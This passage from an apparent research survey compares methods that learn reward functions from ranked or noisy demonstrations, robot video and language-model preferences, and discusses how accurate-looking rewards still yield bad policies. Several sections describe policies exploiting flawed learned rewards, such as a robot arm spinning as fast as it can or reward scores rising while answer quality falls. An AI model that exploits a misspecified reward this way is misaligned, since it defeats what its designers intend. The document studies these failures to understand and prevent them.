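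The gap between reward accuracy and policy performance is even clearer in the repeated runs by Cui and colleagues. Three runs of SSRR on HalfCheetah produced rewards with correlations of 0.971, 0.955 and 0.969, and the resulting policies returned 1,727, 2,419 and −699. The reward with the lowest correlation produced the best policy, while the third reward, with a correlation close to the highest, produced a policy far worse than the demonstration. Among the hand-picked curves, the exponential had the highest average correlation, 0.983, and the lowest average return. One of its runs, also with a correlation of 0.983, returned −397.

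The correlation is high partly because the trajectories range from nearly random to good, so a reward can score well just by telling bad from good. Suppose half the trajectories have true returns around 0 and half around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 150 within each half. A reward that gives one return to every trajectory in the first half and a higher one to every trajectory in the second has a correlation of 0.96 with the true returns, although it can't tell which of two good trajectories is better. A policy optimiser needs the reward to make that distinction, and the optimiser also produces behaviour that appears in neither half.

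Chen and colleagues describe another way to get a misleadingly high correlation. Hopper normally ends an episode when the robot falls, so the true return depends almost entirely on how long the robot stays up, and even a constant positive reward would correlate almost perfectly with it. Chen and colleagues turned off this rule for Hopper and for Ant, a four-legged robot. Li and colleagues follow the same procedure for computing correlations but don't mention turning off the rule.

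Chen and colleagues report that, with the rule off, SSRR's correlations averaged 0.941 on HalfCheetah, 0.940 on Hopper and 0.970 on Ant. D-REX, using its own cloned policies, averaged 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621. Much of the difference on Hopper comes from the noisy trajectories, not the loss. D-REX's correlation there rose to 0.880 when it learned from SSRR's trajectories, and SSRR's fell to −0.050 when it learned from D-REX's. The loss mattered more on Ant, where D-REX reached only 0.199 with SSRR's trajectories.

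For each method, Chen and colleagues then trained policies only on the reward that correlated best with the true reward, out of five. Cui and colleagues object that nobody can make this choice in a real task, where the true reward is unknown. In their own three SSRR runs, choosing by correlation would also have selected the policy that returned 1,727 over the one that returned 2,419. This selection may partly explain why estimates of SSRR's performance differ so much between studies.

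| Study | SSRR score reported | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Policy from the best-correlated reward of five | 2,853 | 3,298 |
| Cui and colleagues | Average of three runs | 1,149 | 1,917 |
| Li and colleagues | Average of three seeds | 1,991 | 1,477 |

The studies also differ in their demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic instead of PPO. DRASRL's HalfCheetah score is well above all three SSRR scores. On Hopper, DRASRL's score of 2,073 is only slightly above SSRR's second score and far below its first, so the evidence that DRASRL beats SSRR is much weaker there.

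### Later methods

We know of no independent replication of DRASRL and no later paper that compares its own method with it, although a paper on another subject could include such a comparison. Two recent papers on imperfect demonstrations used other methods. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) used D-REX as its benchmark for learning to play capture-the-flag with autonomous boats. It rejected SSRR because the adversarial step takes a lot of computation and tends to do badly on complex problems, and because the curve SSRR assumes may bias the reward.

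Crowley and colleagues also observe that HalfCheetah and Hopper repeat one motion, so a short snippet can represent the whole task. In capture-the-flag, two snippets may show different parts of the game, such as attacking and defending, so comparing them makes little sense. Their method therefore compares whole games. It still ranks them by noise but discards any pair in which the noisier game had the better score or result. This removes some of the ranking's errors by using information about the true objective, which D-REX and DRASRL do not use.

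In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use data from several demonstrators of unknown skill instead of ranking demonstrations by noise. They train a classifier to predict who produced each action, then use the differences between demonstrators to estimate each one's skill and how likely each action is to be optimal. They use a few expert labels to determine which group of actions is the good one. Their table of representative methods includes no method that ranks trajectories by noise, so their work doesn't test DRASRL's claim either.

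## Evidence from robot video and language-model reward models

The DRASRL experiments do not show whether better-sized reward gaps improved the policies or whether any reward with a fixed scale would have done as well. Robot video allows a more direct comparison because one recording provides both a ranking and a distance. If the demonstrator completes the task, a later frame ranks above an earlier one, and the time between them measures the distance. In language-model training, people can provide both by stating which answer they prefer and how strongly.

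### Order and elapsed time as labels

*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) uses only the order of the video frames. Its ranking loss trains a network to score the later of two frames higher.

Other methods also use the time between frames. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, show a network a start frame, a goal frame and a frame in between, and train it to predict what fraction of the way the middle frame has got. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network to predict the signed time from one frame to another:

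d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

Here u and v are the positions of the two frames and T is the number of frames in the video. If the second frame comes before the first, the target is negative, so the network trains on examples of lost progress even though every demonstration succeeds.

These three methods apply their losses to the network's output, which supplies the reward. *VIP* (2022) instead applies its loss to an image encoder's features, training the encoder so that a frame's features get closer to the goal image's features as the task proceeds. The reward comes from the distance between the two sets of features. All four research groups trained policies with their methods.

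A video of the full corridor walk has eleven frames, so TimeRewarder's target for each "forward" is 0.1, the same value as in the shaped reward. A demonstrator with the original reward would produce an identical video. Using elapsed time as a label therefore selects one of the rewards that fit the video and rules out the others only by assumption.

### Ranking frames, and where it breaks down

Scores from a frame ranking are reliable only near the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-wall maze and 20 demonstrations. The ranking gave high scores to places the demonstrator never visited, and an agent that always moved towards a higher score might not have reached the goal.

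Their remedy is to add a classifier that estimates the probability D(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations and not from the current policy. The reward becomes

r(s) = log p(s) + α[log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))]

where p(s) is the score squashed into the range from 0 to 1 and α sets the classifier's weight. The ranking stays fixed, but the classifier keeps learning during policy training. If the policy finds a strange state with a high score, the classifier can therefore learn to lower its reward.

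Yang and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm against GAIL, which resembles their method without the ranking. Both learned to reach and to push an object. GAIL failed to push an object around an obstacle, open a drawer or draw, and it left 60% of the objects on the table in a sweeping task. The ranking method learned all six tasks. These results are good evidence that order information can improve a policy when a classifier keeps the policy near the demonstrations.

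The results in simulation were more mixed. The method clearly led on four of eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. A competing method that matches the agent's trajectory to the expert's did better on two others, door opening and pushing.

PROGRESSOR also corrects its reward during policy training. For frames from the agent's own attempts, further training lowers the network's progress estimate to 90% of its value, while frames from the demonstrations keep their original targets. Ayalew and colleagues compared PROGRESSOR with Rank2Reward and two other methods on six Meta-World tasks, over 1.5 million steps and five seeds. PROGRESSOR did better than the others on most tasks, and on two its returns overtook theirs within a tenth of the training.

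Distance labels are only one possible reason for this lead, since the two methods also correct their rewards differently. Without the correction, PROGRESSOR still beat every other method at opening a drawer and reaching, but it did much worse on harder tasks such as hammering. The correction can also hurt performance. On the reaching task, returns fell later in training, probably because the agent had become nearly as good as the expert and the method kept lowering its estimate of the agent's progress.

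### TimeRewarder against the earlier methods

Liu and colleagues made the most controlled comparison. They gave each method the same pretrained image network, the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and 100 videos for each of ten Meta-World tasks, and ran eight seeds. They froze TimeRewarder's network before policy training, as DRASRL does.

TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten tasks, ahead of Rank2Reward, VIP and PROGRESSOR. Its success rate was nearly 100% on nine tasks after 200,000 steps. It also beat the benchmark's own hand-written reward on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the hand-written reward giving little information about progress before the robot touches the object.

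They then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Change to TimeRewarder | Tasks where performance fell most clearly |
|---|---|
| Train only on pairs in forward order | Pushing with a stick, basketball |
| Sample all time gaps equally often | Pushing with a stick, opening a window |
| Predict the distance as a single number instead of a distribution over 20 bins | Basketball, disassembling |

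The second change is that TimeRewarder samples a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. In a video of 101 frames, this makes about 19% of the training pairs neighbours, compared with 1% if all gaps were equally likely. This matters because the policy's reward comes from neighbouring frames.

The first change removes the examples of going backwards, and the reward then scores failed grasps as partial successes. When Liu and colleagues added reversed examples to PROGRESSOR, it improved on closing a window and opening a drawer but stayed well behind TimeRewarder on basketball and pushing with a stick. Some of TimeRewarder's lead therefore comes from its choice of training pairs.

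None of these tests isolates the effect of the distance's size. A test that did would keep the same network and frame pairs but replace each distance with its sign, so that the label indicates only which frame came later. Liu and colleagues tried a version that recovers the order of 32 shuffled frames, and it performed worse, but it also changed the training task and the network's output. Rank2Reward is the nearest comparison, but unlike TimeRewarder, it scores frames one at a time and uses a classifier.

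(The comparison with VIP has a complication of its own. Liu and colleagues show that the loss in VIP's published code has no minimum. For a path of ten steps and γ = 0.9, one family of solutions has a loss of 1 − 0.35c, where c stretches all the feature distances by the same factor. Training can therefore lower the loss forever by increasing c, much as a ranking loss falls when all the rewards double.)

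### Better policies without less ambiguity

In the main TimeRewarder experiment, every method also gave the agent a bonus for completing the task. This bonus comes from the true objective, so the policies did not learn from the distances alone. Liu and colleagues set its weight to ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 attempts. When they removed the bonus, the agents made partial progress but completed no tasks within 200,000 steps. The agents might have completed tasks with longer training, since Ayalew and colleagues trained PROGRESSOR's policies for over seven times as long without a bonus.

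In theory, TimeRewarder's distances correspond to changes in value. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the goal, with no discounting. The value of a state on the best path is then minus the number of steps left, so a step raises the value by as much as it reduces that number. Liu and colleagues relate this to potential shaping. If the network were exact everywhere, adding its output to the bonus would not change the best policy and would only make it easier to find.

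A distance-based reward can therefore improve a policy a great deal without reducing ambiguity about the task. DRASRL's gain on HalfCheetah might likewise come from a reward that is easier to optimise.

### Accurate order in navigation

*VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) compares ways of training a distance predictor for robot navigation. The network takes the robot's current view and an image of the goal, and predicts how many steps separate them. The researchers scored each version with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the predictions put all the frames in the right order and 0 if the order is random. The table gives τ for simulated buildings from two collections, HM3D and Gibson, with paths of up to 20 or 100 steps.

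| Training objective | HM3D, 20 | HM3D, 100 | Gibson, 20 | Gibson, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, with a confidence estimate | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Distance, squared error | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| VIP's objective | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Quasimetric objective | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The confidence estimate lets the network give less weight to pairs whose distance it can't estimate reliably, such as views from different rooms. The quasimetric objective requires distances to obey the triangle inequality but allows the distance from one state to another to differ from the distance back. In these tests, networks trained with this objective tended to underestimate long distances.

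Training on distances can produce a good ranking. But none of the four objectives is a pairwise ranking loss, and τ doesn't measure the sizes of the gaps, so the experiment can't show whether distances contain useful information beyond order.

Milikic and colleagues also tested navigation. They trained one policy in simulation, kept it fixed, and gave it distances from different predictors. The policy reached the goal in 58.7% of HM3D episodes with VLD, 37.6% with ViNT, an earlier navigation model that they retrained on their data, and 15.1% with a retrained VIP. The success rates follow the same order as the predictors' τ scores. However, the policy used the predicted distances only as an input, and its reward came from the simulator's true distances. The policy had also trained on errors modelled on VLD's, which gives VLD an advantage.

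Those errors can make a policy fail even if it performed well in training. A policy trained on the true distance with generic noise added succeeded in 94.4% of episodes with that signal, but in only 4.9% when VLD replaced it. VLD's errors depend on where the robot is looking, and the policy had not trained with errors of that kind. A learned reward can have the same problem, because its average accuracy doesn't show where the policy will encounter its errors.

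### A margin that grows with time

TEXB-IRL puts a ranking and a distance into one loss on the predicted reward. Naranjo-Campos, Victores and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Expert-Based Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take two states from one demonstration, at times t_i and t_j measured as fractions of its length, with t_j the later. The loss for the pair is

log(1 + exp[α(t_j − t_i) − (r(s_j) − r(s_i))])

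With α = 0, this is the ordinary ranking loss. When α is positive, the loss favors a larger reward gap between states that are further apart in time. A second loss of the same form pushes the scores of demonstrated states above those of states the current policy visits, by a fixed margin.

The experiments use α = 0.05, so the time between two states has little effect on the loss. For a reward gap of 0.5, the loss is 0.493 if the states are at opposite ends of a demonstration and 0.474 if they are only 1% of its length apart. At this setting, the method is nearly the same as ranking with an added separation loss.

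Naranjo-Campos and colleagues trained policies on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and reaching with a robot arm. TEXB-IRL's final performance was similar to GAIL's on both, although GAIL learns only to distinguish the expert's behavior from the agent's. Of the four methods compared on the pendulum, TEXB-IRL learned the reward that looked most like the true one, but it didn't produce a better policy. They didn't ablate either loss, so the study doesn't establish what the temporal loss adds.

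### When later is not closer to success

All these methods that learn from time assume that a demonstrator gets steadily closer to success. Yang and colleagues state explicitly that they assume the demonstrations are optimal and that optimal behaviour makes monotonic progress towards the goal. DRASRL is meant for sub-optimal demonstrations, where this assumption often fails. If a walker always leaves the corridor at the eighth step, a reward based on time would rank the frame that shows the walker leaving highest, because it comes last.

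Even an expert may have to return to the same view during a task. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts something in it and moves back through its earlier position. The hand is four steps from the end on the first visit and one step from the end on the second. A network that sees only single frames can't tell the visits apart, so it predicts the average, 2.5 steps. The table shows how this affects its progress estimates.

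| Frame | True steps left | Predicted steps left | Apparent progress since the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | – |
| Hand near the drawer | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second position | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Third position | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hand near the drawer again | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Two of the expert's five necessary steps look like mistakes. As Liu and colleagues suggest, giving the network several recent frames would let it distinguish the two visits.

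Some recordings have no goal. When Milikic and colleagues trained VLD only on real-world video, mostly of people walking through cities, τ fell to between 0.07 and 0.12 in the simulated buildings and was only 0.23 on held-out walking videos, with paths of up to 50 steps. They attribute this to the walkers' lack of a destination, since the last frame of a walk isn't what the walker was trying to reach. Adding simulated walks towards a goal raised τ on the walking videos to 0.69.

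Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. In some videos, the robot does not get steadily closer to success over time. It may move without achieving anything, put an object in the wrong place, or succeed and then undo its work. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones, but their step-by-step rewards followed how far the attempt had advanced more closely than whether the robot had met the task's conditions.

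The difference matters because policy optimisation uses the step-by-step rewards. A common test checks whether these rewards rise over a successful video, but Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time would pass. The plots of DRASRL's features, coloured by noise level, have a similar weakness.

### Preference strength in language models

The reward model used to train a language model is usually another language model, with an output layer that gives each answer a single score. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the ranking loss trains the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Developers then train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to produce answers that score highly.

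Comparisons within a prompt leave one harmless ambiguity. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the comparisons, and the policy can't choose its prompts, so the best answers stay the same. The size of the reward gap between two answers matters more, because developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the best policy chooses the better one 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Two reward models that rank answers identically can therefore train different policies, even when the outcome of each answer is certain.

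People can indicate the gap in two ways. They can say that an answer is slightly or much better, and the loss can turn this into a margin m:

−log P, where P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(gap − m)])

For a predicted gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 2.13 with a margin of 3. A strong preference thus pushes the rewards further apart, but the loss keeps falling once the gap exceeds the margin, so it doesn't determine the gap's size. People can also rate each answer, for example from 0 to 4, and the reward model can learn to predict the ratings. Unlike the margin loss, this regression loss has a minimum, which is at the average rating.

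In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and rankings of the same answers and compared reward models trained on each. The best model of each type was about equally accurate, and a combination of the two was more accurate. They trained a policy using the combined reward model, so the policy's performance doesn't show how much the ratings and the rankings each contributed.

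When someone rates one answer as much better than another, they give information about their reward that the answers alone don't contain, whereas DRASRL's noise levels add no new information about the demonstrator. Success with human ratings is therefore evidence that correct reward gaps can help, but it isn't evidence that noise levels provide correct gaps.

### Losses on hidden states

The closest counterpart in language models to DRASRL's loss on features is a method for regularising hidden states, the vectors from which the reward model computes its score. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Rui Yang and colleagues (2024) keep the layer that predicts text alongside the new reward layer, and add losses that train the hidden states to remain useful for generating text while the ranking loss fits the reward.

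The resulting reward models were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data. When the researchers optimised against the learned reward, they also found less of the usual problem in which it keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. This supports the idea that a loss on features can lead to better policies. But the hidden states already contain knowledge from large amounts of text, which the extra losses help to preserve. DRASRL's network has no such knowledge, and its loss trains the features to reflect noise.

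*Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, combines comparisons and distances in one network. One output predicts which of two trajectories better fulfils an instruction. Two others predict success and progress at each frame. For frame t of a T-frame expert video, the progress target is t/T. The three losses have equal weight. Because the outputs are separate, the comparisons can affect the progress estimate only through the shared features. DRASRL does the reverse, applying the ranking loss to the reward and the distance loss to the features.

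### Telling the reward what to ignore

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to reduce ambiguity more directly. Suppose a person guides a robot arm along a curve that avoids a laptop and happens to pass close to the person. The demonstration fits a reward for avoiding the laptop, for staying near the person, or for moving in curves. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" removes most of this ambiguity.

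A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the predicted reward:

penalty = Σ |r(state with one irrelevant number changed) − r(state)|

This loss applies to the reward itself, so a network can't keep the loss low by encoding a forbidden reward in a tiny feature, as it could with DRASRL's distance loss. Enlarging the feature in the last layer would also increase the penalty. Requiring the penalty to be zero excludes every reward that changes when an irrelevant number changes.

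Marking an irrelevant number as relevant leaves some ambiguity in place, but marking a relevant number as irrelevant can exclude the true reward. With clear instructions, the language model kept all the relevant numbers, and 79% of the numbers it kept were relevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", it kept 91% of the relevant numbers. Having a language model also compare the demonstration with the shortest path, to work out what the person meant, made the marks more precise but reduced the share of relevant numbers it kept to 88%.

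Hwang and colleagues handle such errors with a penalty instead of deleting the irrelevant numbers. Deletion worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when they came from the language model. The penalty worked with both kinds of marks, and the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that only gives the reward network the instruction as an input.

On a real robot's demonstrations, average regret was 59.4% lower than that baseline's with perfect marks and 44.8% lower with the language model's marks. Hwang and colleagues measured regret by using each learned reward to pick the best of a fixed set of test trajectories. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so no optimiser searched for unusual behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly.

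## What evidence would show that narrowing improves the policy

DRASRL's third argument is that the distance loss improves the policy by reducing ambiguity. A higher return after adding the loss is consistent with this explanation, but also with several others. The explanation has three causal steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The loss narrows the set of rewards. To show this, someone has to find rewards that fit the ranking but that no network can produce without a high distance loss.
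2. The narrowing removes harmful rewards and keeps the true one. The excluded rewards must be ones that would have misled a policy, and a network that predicts the true reward must still reach a low loss.
3. The policy improves for that reason. The gain should disappear when the distances are wrong and everything else stays the same.

One link can hold without the others. Kim and colleagues point out that the theory behind ranked demonstrations guarantees better performance, which is different from recovering the right set of rewards. This may not matter to someone who uses IRL only to imitate because, as Skalse notes in his doctoral thesis (2025), the inferred reward then doesn't have to match the demonstrator's intentions as long as it helps the learner. A good policy is therefore weak evidence about the first two links.

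### How a small error can cause a large regret

A reward that fits the data well is also weak evidence that the policy trained on it is good. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". In the corridor, for example, suppose the data come from a walker who goes forward 99% of the time at each step, so 1% of the recorded walks end at the first step. Suppose also that the fitted reward is correct except that it gives 2 for leaving at the first step. Its predicted returns are wrong by only 0.02 on average across the recorded walks, but a policy trained on it leaves at once, with a regret of 1.

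An average error below 0.009 guarantees that the policy reaches the goal. For an exit to score at least as high as the full walk, the reward must be off by at least 1 on the gap between them. The rarest exit, at the tenth step, makes up 0.9% of the walks, so even there that error adds at least 0.009 to the average.

Low error thus guarantees low regret only if the data contain enough of every behaviour that the optimiser might choose. The corridor has only eleven possible trajectories, but a robot can move in ways that make up a millionth of the data or none of it. The largest error that still guarantees low regret shrinks with that share.

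### Accurate rewards and a spinning arm

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure with data much like D-REX's. They ran expert policies at six noise levels from 0 to 1 and fitted rewards to as many as 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They labelled the pairs by true return, which is more reliable than labelling them by noise level. The table gives the results with the most data, averaged over three seeds.

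| Simulated task | Unseen pairs ordered correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so the policy carried the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation correlated with slightly higher true rewards in the training data, and the policy spun the arm as fast as it could. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, where the network relies on something that only correlates with what the person wants.

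Adding more comparisons of the same kind helped little. On the reaching task, success rose from 4.0% with 780 pairs to 5.3% with 7,140 and 10.0% with 52,326. Removing inputs that the true reward does not depend on, such as joint speeds, helped much more.

Poor optimisation of a good reward can also produce a bad policy. To distinguish this from a bad reward, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and a policy trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so the reward was at fault. On HalfCheetah with the most data, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191 and the good one 816. The learned reward was correctly higher for the good policy, but the optimiser hadn't found it.

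That result is directly relevant to DRASRL, whose clearest gain is on HalfCheetah. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, so a ranking learned from enough pairs may already identify a good reward. If so, the distance loss might help the optimiser without resolving any important ambiguity.

### What makes a reward good to optimise

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in language models, a reward is easier to optimise when it varies more among the answers the policy currently gives, a property called reward variance. Training favours answers that score above the policy's average, so it changes the policy slowly when all the likely answers score about the same, even if the reward ranks them correctly.

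The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a proven lower bound proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the reward used for training.

One experiment tested this by training a language model, Pythia-2.8B, on several rewards with the same overall scale. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the true reward, and a modified version of it kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores.

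| Reward used in training | Variance | Policy's own answers ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, highest variance | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. Across the five learned rewards and the squeezed one, the gain after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where the gains from the learned rewards levelled off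 sooner and could reverse.

DRASRL's distance loss might have a similar effect. If it spreads out the rewards for behaviour that an untrained robot produces, a policy will improve faster even when the set of possible rewards is unchanged. Measuring the policy after a fixed number of training steps would not show whether the gain came from faster learning or a better reward.

An error in the reward can even speed up training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulate a policy that chooses among several answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a middling one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the middling answer than the best one, training on the true reward makes it concentrate on the middling answer and stall. Lowering that answer's reward to −1 makes the policy move directly to the best one. The researchers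 prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the policy is unlikely enough to give the best answer at the start.

The same effect occurred when a small language model was trained to follow two instructions at once. If the model started out much better at one instruction than the other, giving it half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

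Shang and colleagues then devised a version of ranking accuracy that does not count errors that are unlikely to do harm. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. The new version usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4.

By contrast, *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between reward accuracy and policy performance in simulated robot tasks. It measures accuracy by the average absolute error on unseen trajectories. This penalises wrong magnitudes, which ranking accuracy ignores, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. In the same experiments, a reward for progress worked about equally well whether it was discrete or continuous, which suggests that exact reward gaps may matter less than DRASRL's argument requires.

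### Distances between reward functions

If accuracy is an unreliable guide, researchers can instead measure how far the learned reward is from the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC for this purpose. Gleave and colleagues object that testing a reward by training a policy can hide errors. For example, if a reward puts the worse options in the wrong order, the mistake doesn't affect the policy's choice until the best option is unavailable.

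EPIC first removes potential shaping. It replaces the reward for each transition from s to s′ with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping adds to the first term, it subtracts the same amount from the average. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

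D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 when the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are opposites. By design, it ignores shaping, positive scaling and added constants. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is therefore a pseudometric, so two different rewards can be at distance 0.

A small EPIC distance limits regret. If R is the true reward, an agent that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

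16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that no transition is more than K times as frequent under either reward's optimal policy, at any time step, as it is in the coverage distribution.

This guarantee is hard to use. K is at least 1, so with γ = 0.99 and ‖R‖ = 1 the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance. A reward of 1 at every step would return 100, and keeping regret below a tenth of that requires a correlation above 0.9999. If the learned reward leads the agent to do something outside the coverage distribution, no K is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply.

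The choice of coverage can also change which learned reward measures as closer to the true reward. In one comparison by Tien and colleagues, a larger reward network had a lower EPIC distance from the true reward than a smaller one on the states used for reward learning (0.210 against 0.233), but a higher distance on the states visited during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

A large distance also doesn't prove that a reward is harmful. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves the agent at random regardless of the agent's actions. Every policy then has the same return, so even the worst reward causes no regret.

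EPIC's adjustment also has a practical weakness, because it combines states and actions that may never occur together. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that this requires evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses only transitions that the environment allows. In the corridor, it would leave out the jump from the third step to the goal. That makes sense while the environment stays the same, but if the floor turns slippery, the rewards for previously impossible moves become important.

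STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a more general family of distances that includes both approaches. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues designed it to bound worst-case regret from below as well as above in a given environment, so that a large distance implies high worst-case regret. The distance can be difficult to estimate. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues computed a distance of 0.67 on HalfCheetah between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the distance should have been 0. A reward with a small bonus for an unrelated goal was closer to the true reward, at 0.25.

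None of these distances measures how easy a reward is to optimise. In principle, the distance between a reward and a shaped version of it is zero, although shaping can greatly change how quickly a real agent learns.

### Scoring a reward when the true one is unknown

EPIC, DARD and STARC need the true reward, which is available in a benchmark but not in practice. Wang and colleagues propose a score that needs only pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories. They assume that the preferred ones come from an optimal expert.

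1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is to the expert.
2. Clone the rejected trajectories to get a starting policy.
3. Shift this policy step by step towards actions that are more valuable to the expert. With exact estimates, every step provably improves the policy.
4. Use the candidate reward to rank the resulting policies, and correlate its ranking with the order in which step 3 produced them.

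The result, called PPAC, ranges from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues tested it on rewards they built to be progressively worse. They also tested an existing score based only on pairwise preferences, and a variant of PPAC that replaces step 3 with a clone run at increasing noise, as in D-REX. The table shows averages over ten grid tasks in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door.

| Candidate reward | PPAC | PPAC with noise levels | Pairwise score |
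|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1 |
| True reward, shaped | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Small bonus for another goal | 0.64 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Large bonus for another goal | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Constant | −0.94 | −0.91 | −1 |

The pairwise score can't distinguish the true reward from one with a large bonus for the wrong goal. This supports the view that a few coarse comparisons leave harmful ambiguity. PPAC distinguishes the two rewards by adding intermediate policies, which provide more order information without using distances.

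The noise-level column is also a small test of the assumption, shared by D-REX and DRASRL, that more noise makes the clone worse. If this always held, the true reward would score 1. It scored 0.83 on the grid tasks and 0.94 on HalfCheetah. Each grid task has five policies, so swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the score by 0.1. The average shortfall on the grids is therefore smaller than two such swaps would cause.

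Wang and colleagues evaluated PPAC against the intended order of the rewards, not against the returns of policies trained on them. They describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient, because PPAC checks a reward only on the behaviour that the trajectories cover. PPAC would also mislead a learner whose preferred trajectories all come from a walker who leaves at the eighth step. PPAC could screen out bad rewards before training, but testing the third link still requires trained policies.

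### An experiment to separate the links

We designed the experiment below and know of nobody who has run it. It compares five ways of training the same reward network, using the same noisy trajectories, starting weights, weight decay and number of updates.

| Condition | Loss added to the ranking loss | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking alone | None | What does the order achieve by itself? |
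| Distances on features | DRASRL's soft-label loss | Does DRASRL's loss help? |
| Distances on returns | Squared error between each gap in predicted return and the difference in noise | Does it help to constrain the reward directly? |
| Shuffled distances | The soft-label loss with the noise levels randomly reassigned | Do the distances have to be right? |
| Unrelated loss | Reconstructing the observation from the features | Would any extra loss on the features do? |

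The shuffling applies only to the distance loss. For example, trajectories from noise level 0.05 might count as level 0.70 throughout training, while the ranking still uses 0.05. The network has the same target values to match, but those values no longer reflect which policies are close together. Shuffled targets are probably harder to learn, which is one reason to also include the unrelated loss.

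Each condition gets the same number of tuning attempts, which are judged by the ranking loss on held-out pairs and never by true return. Before policy training, every reward is divided by its standard deviation over a shared set of trajectories.

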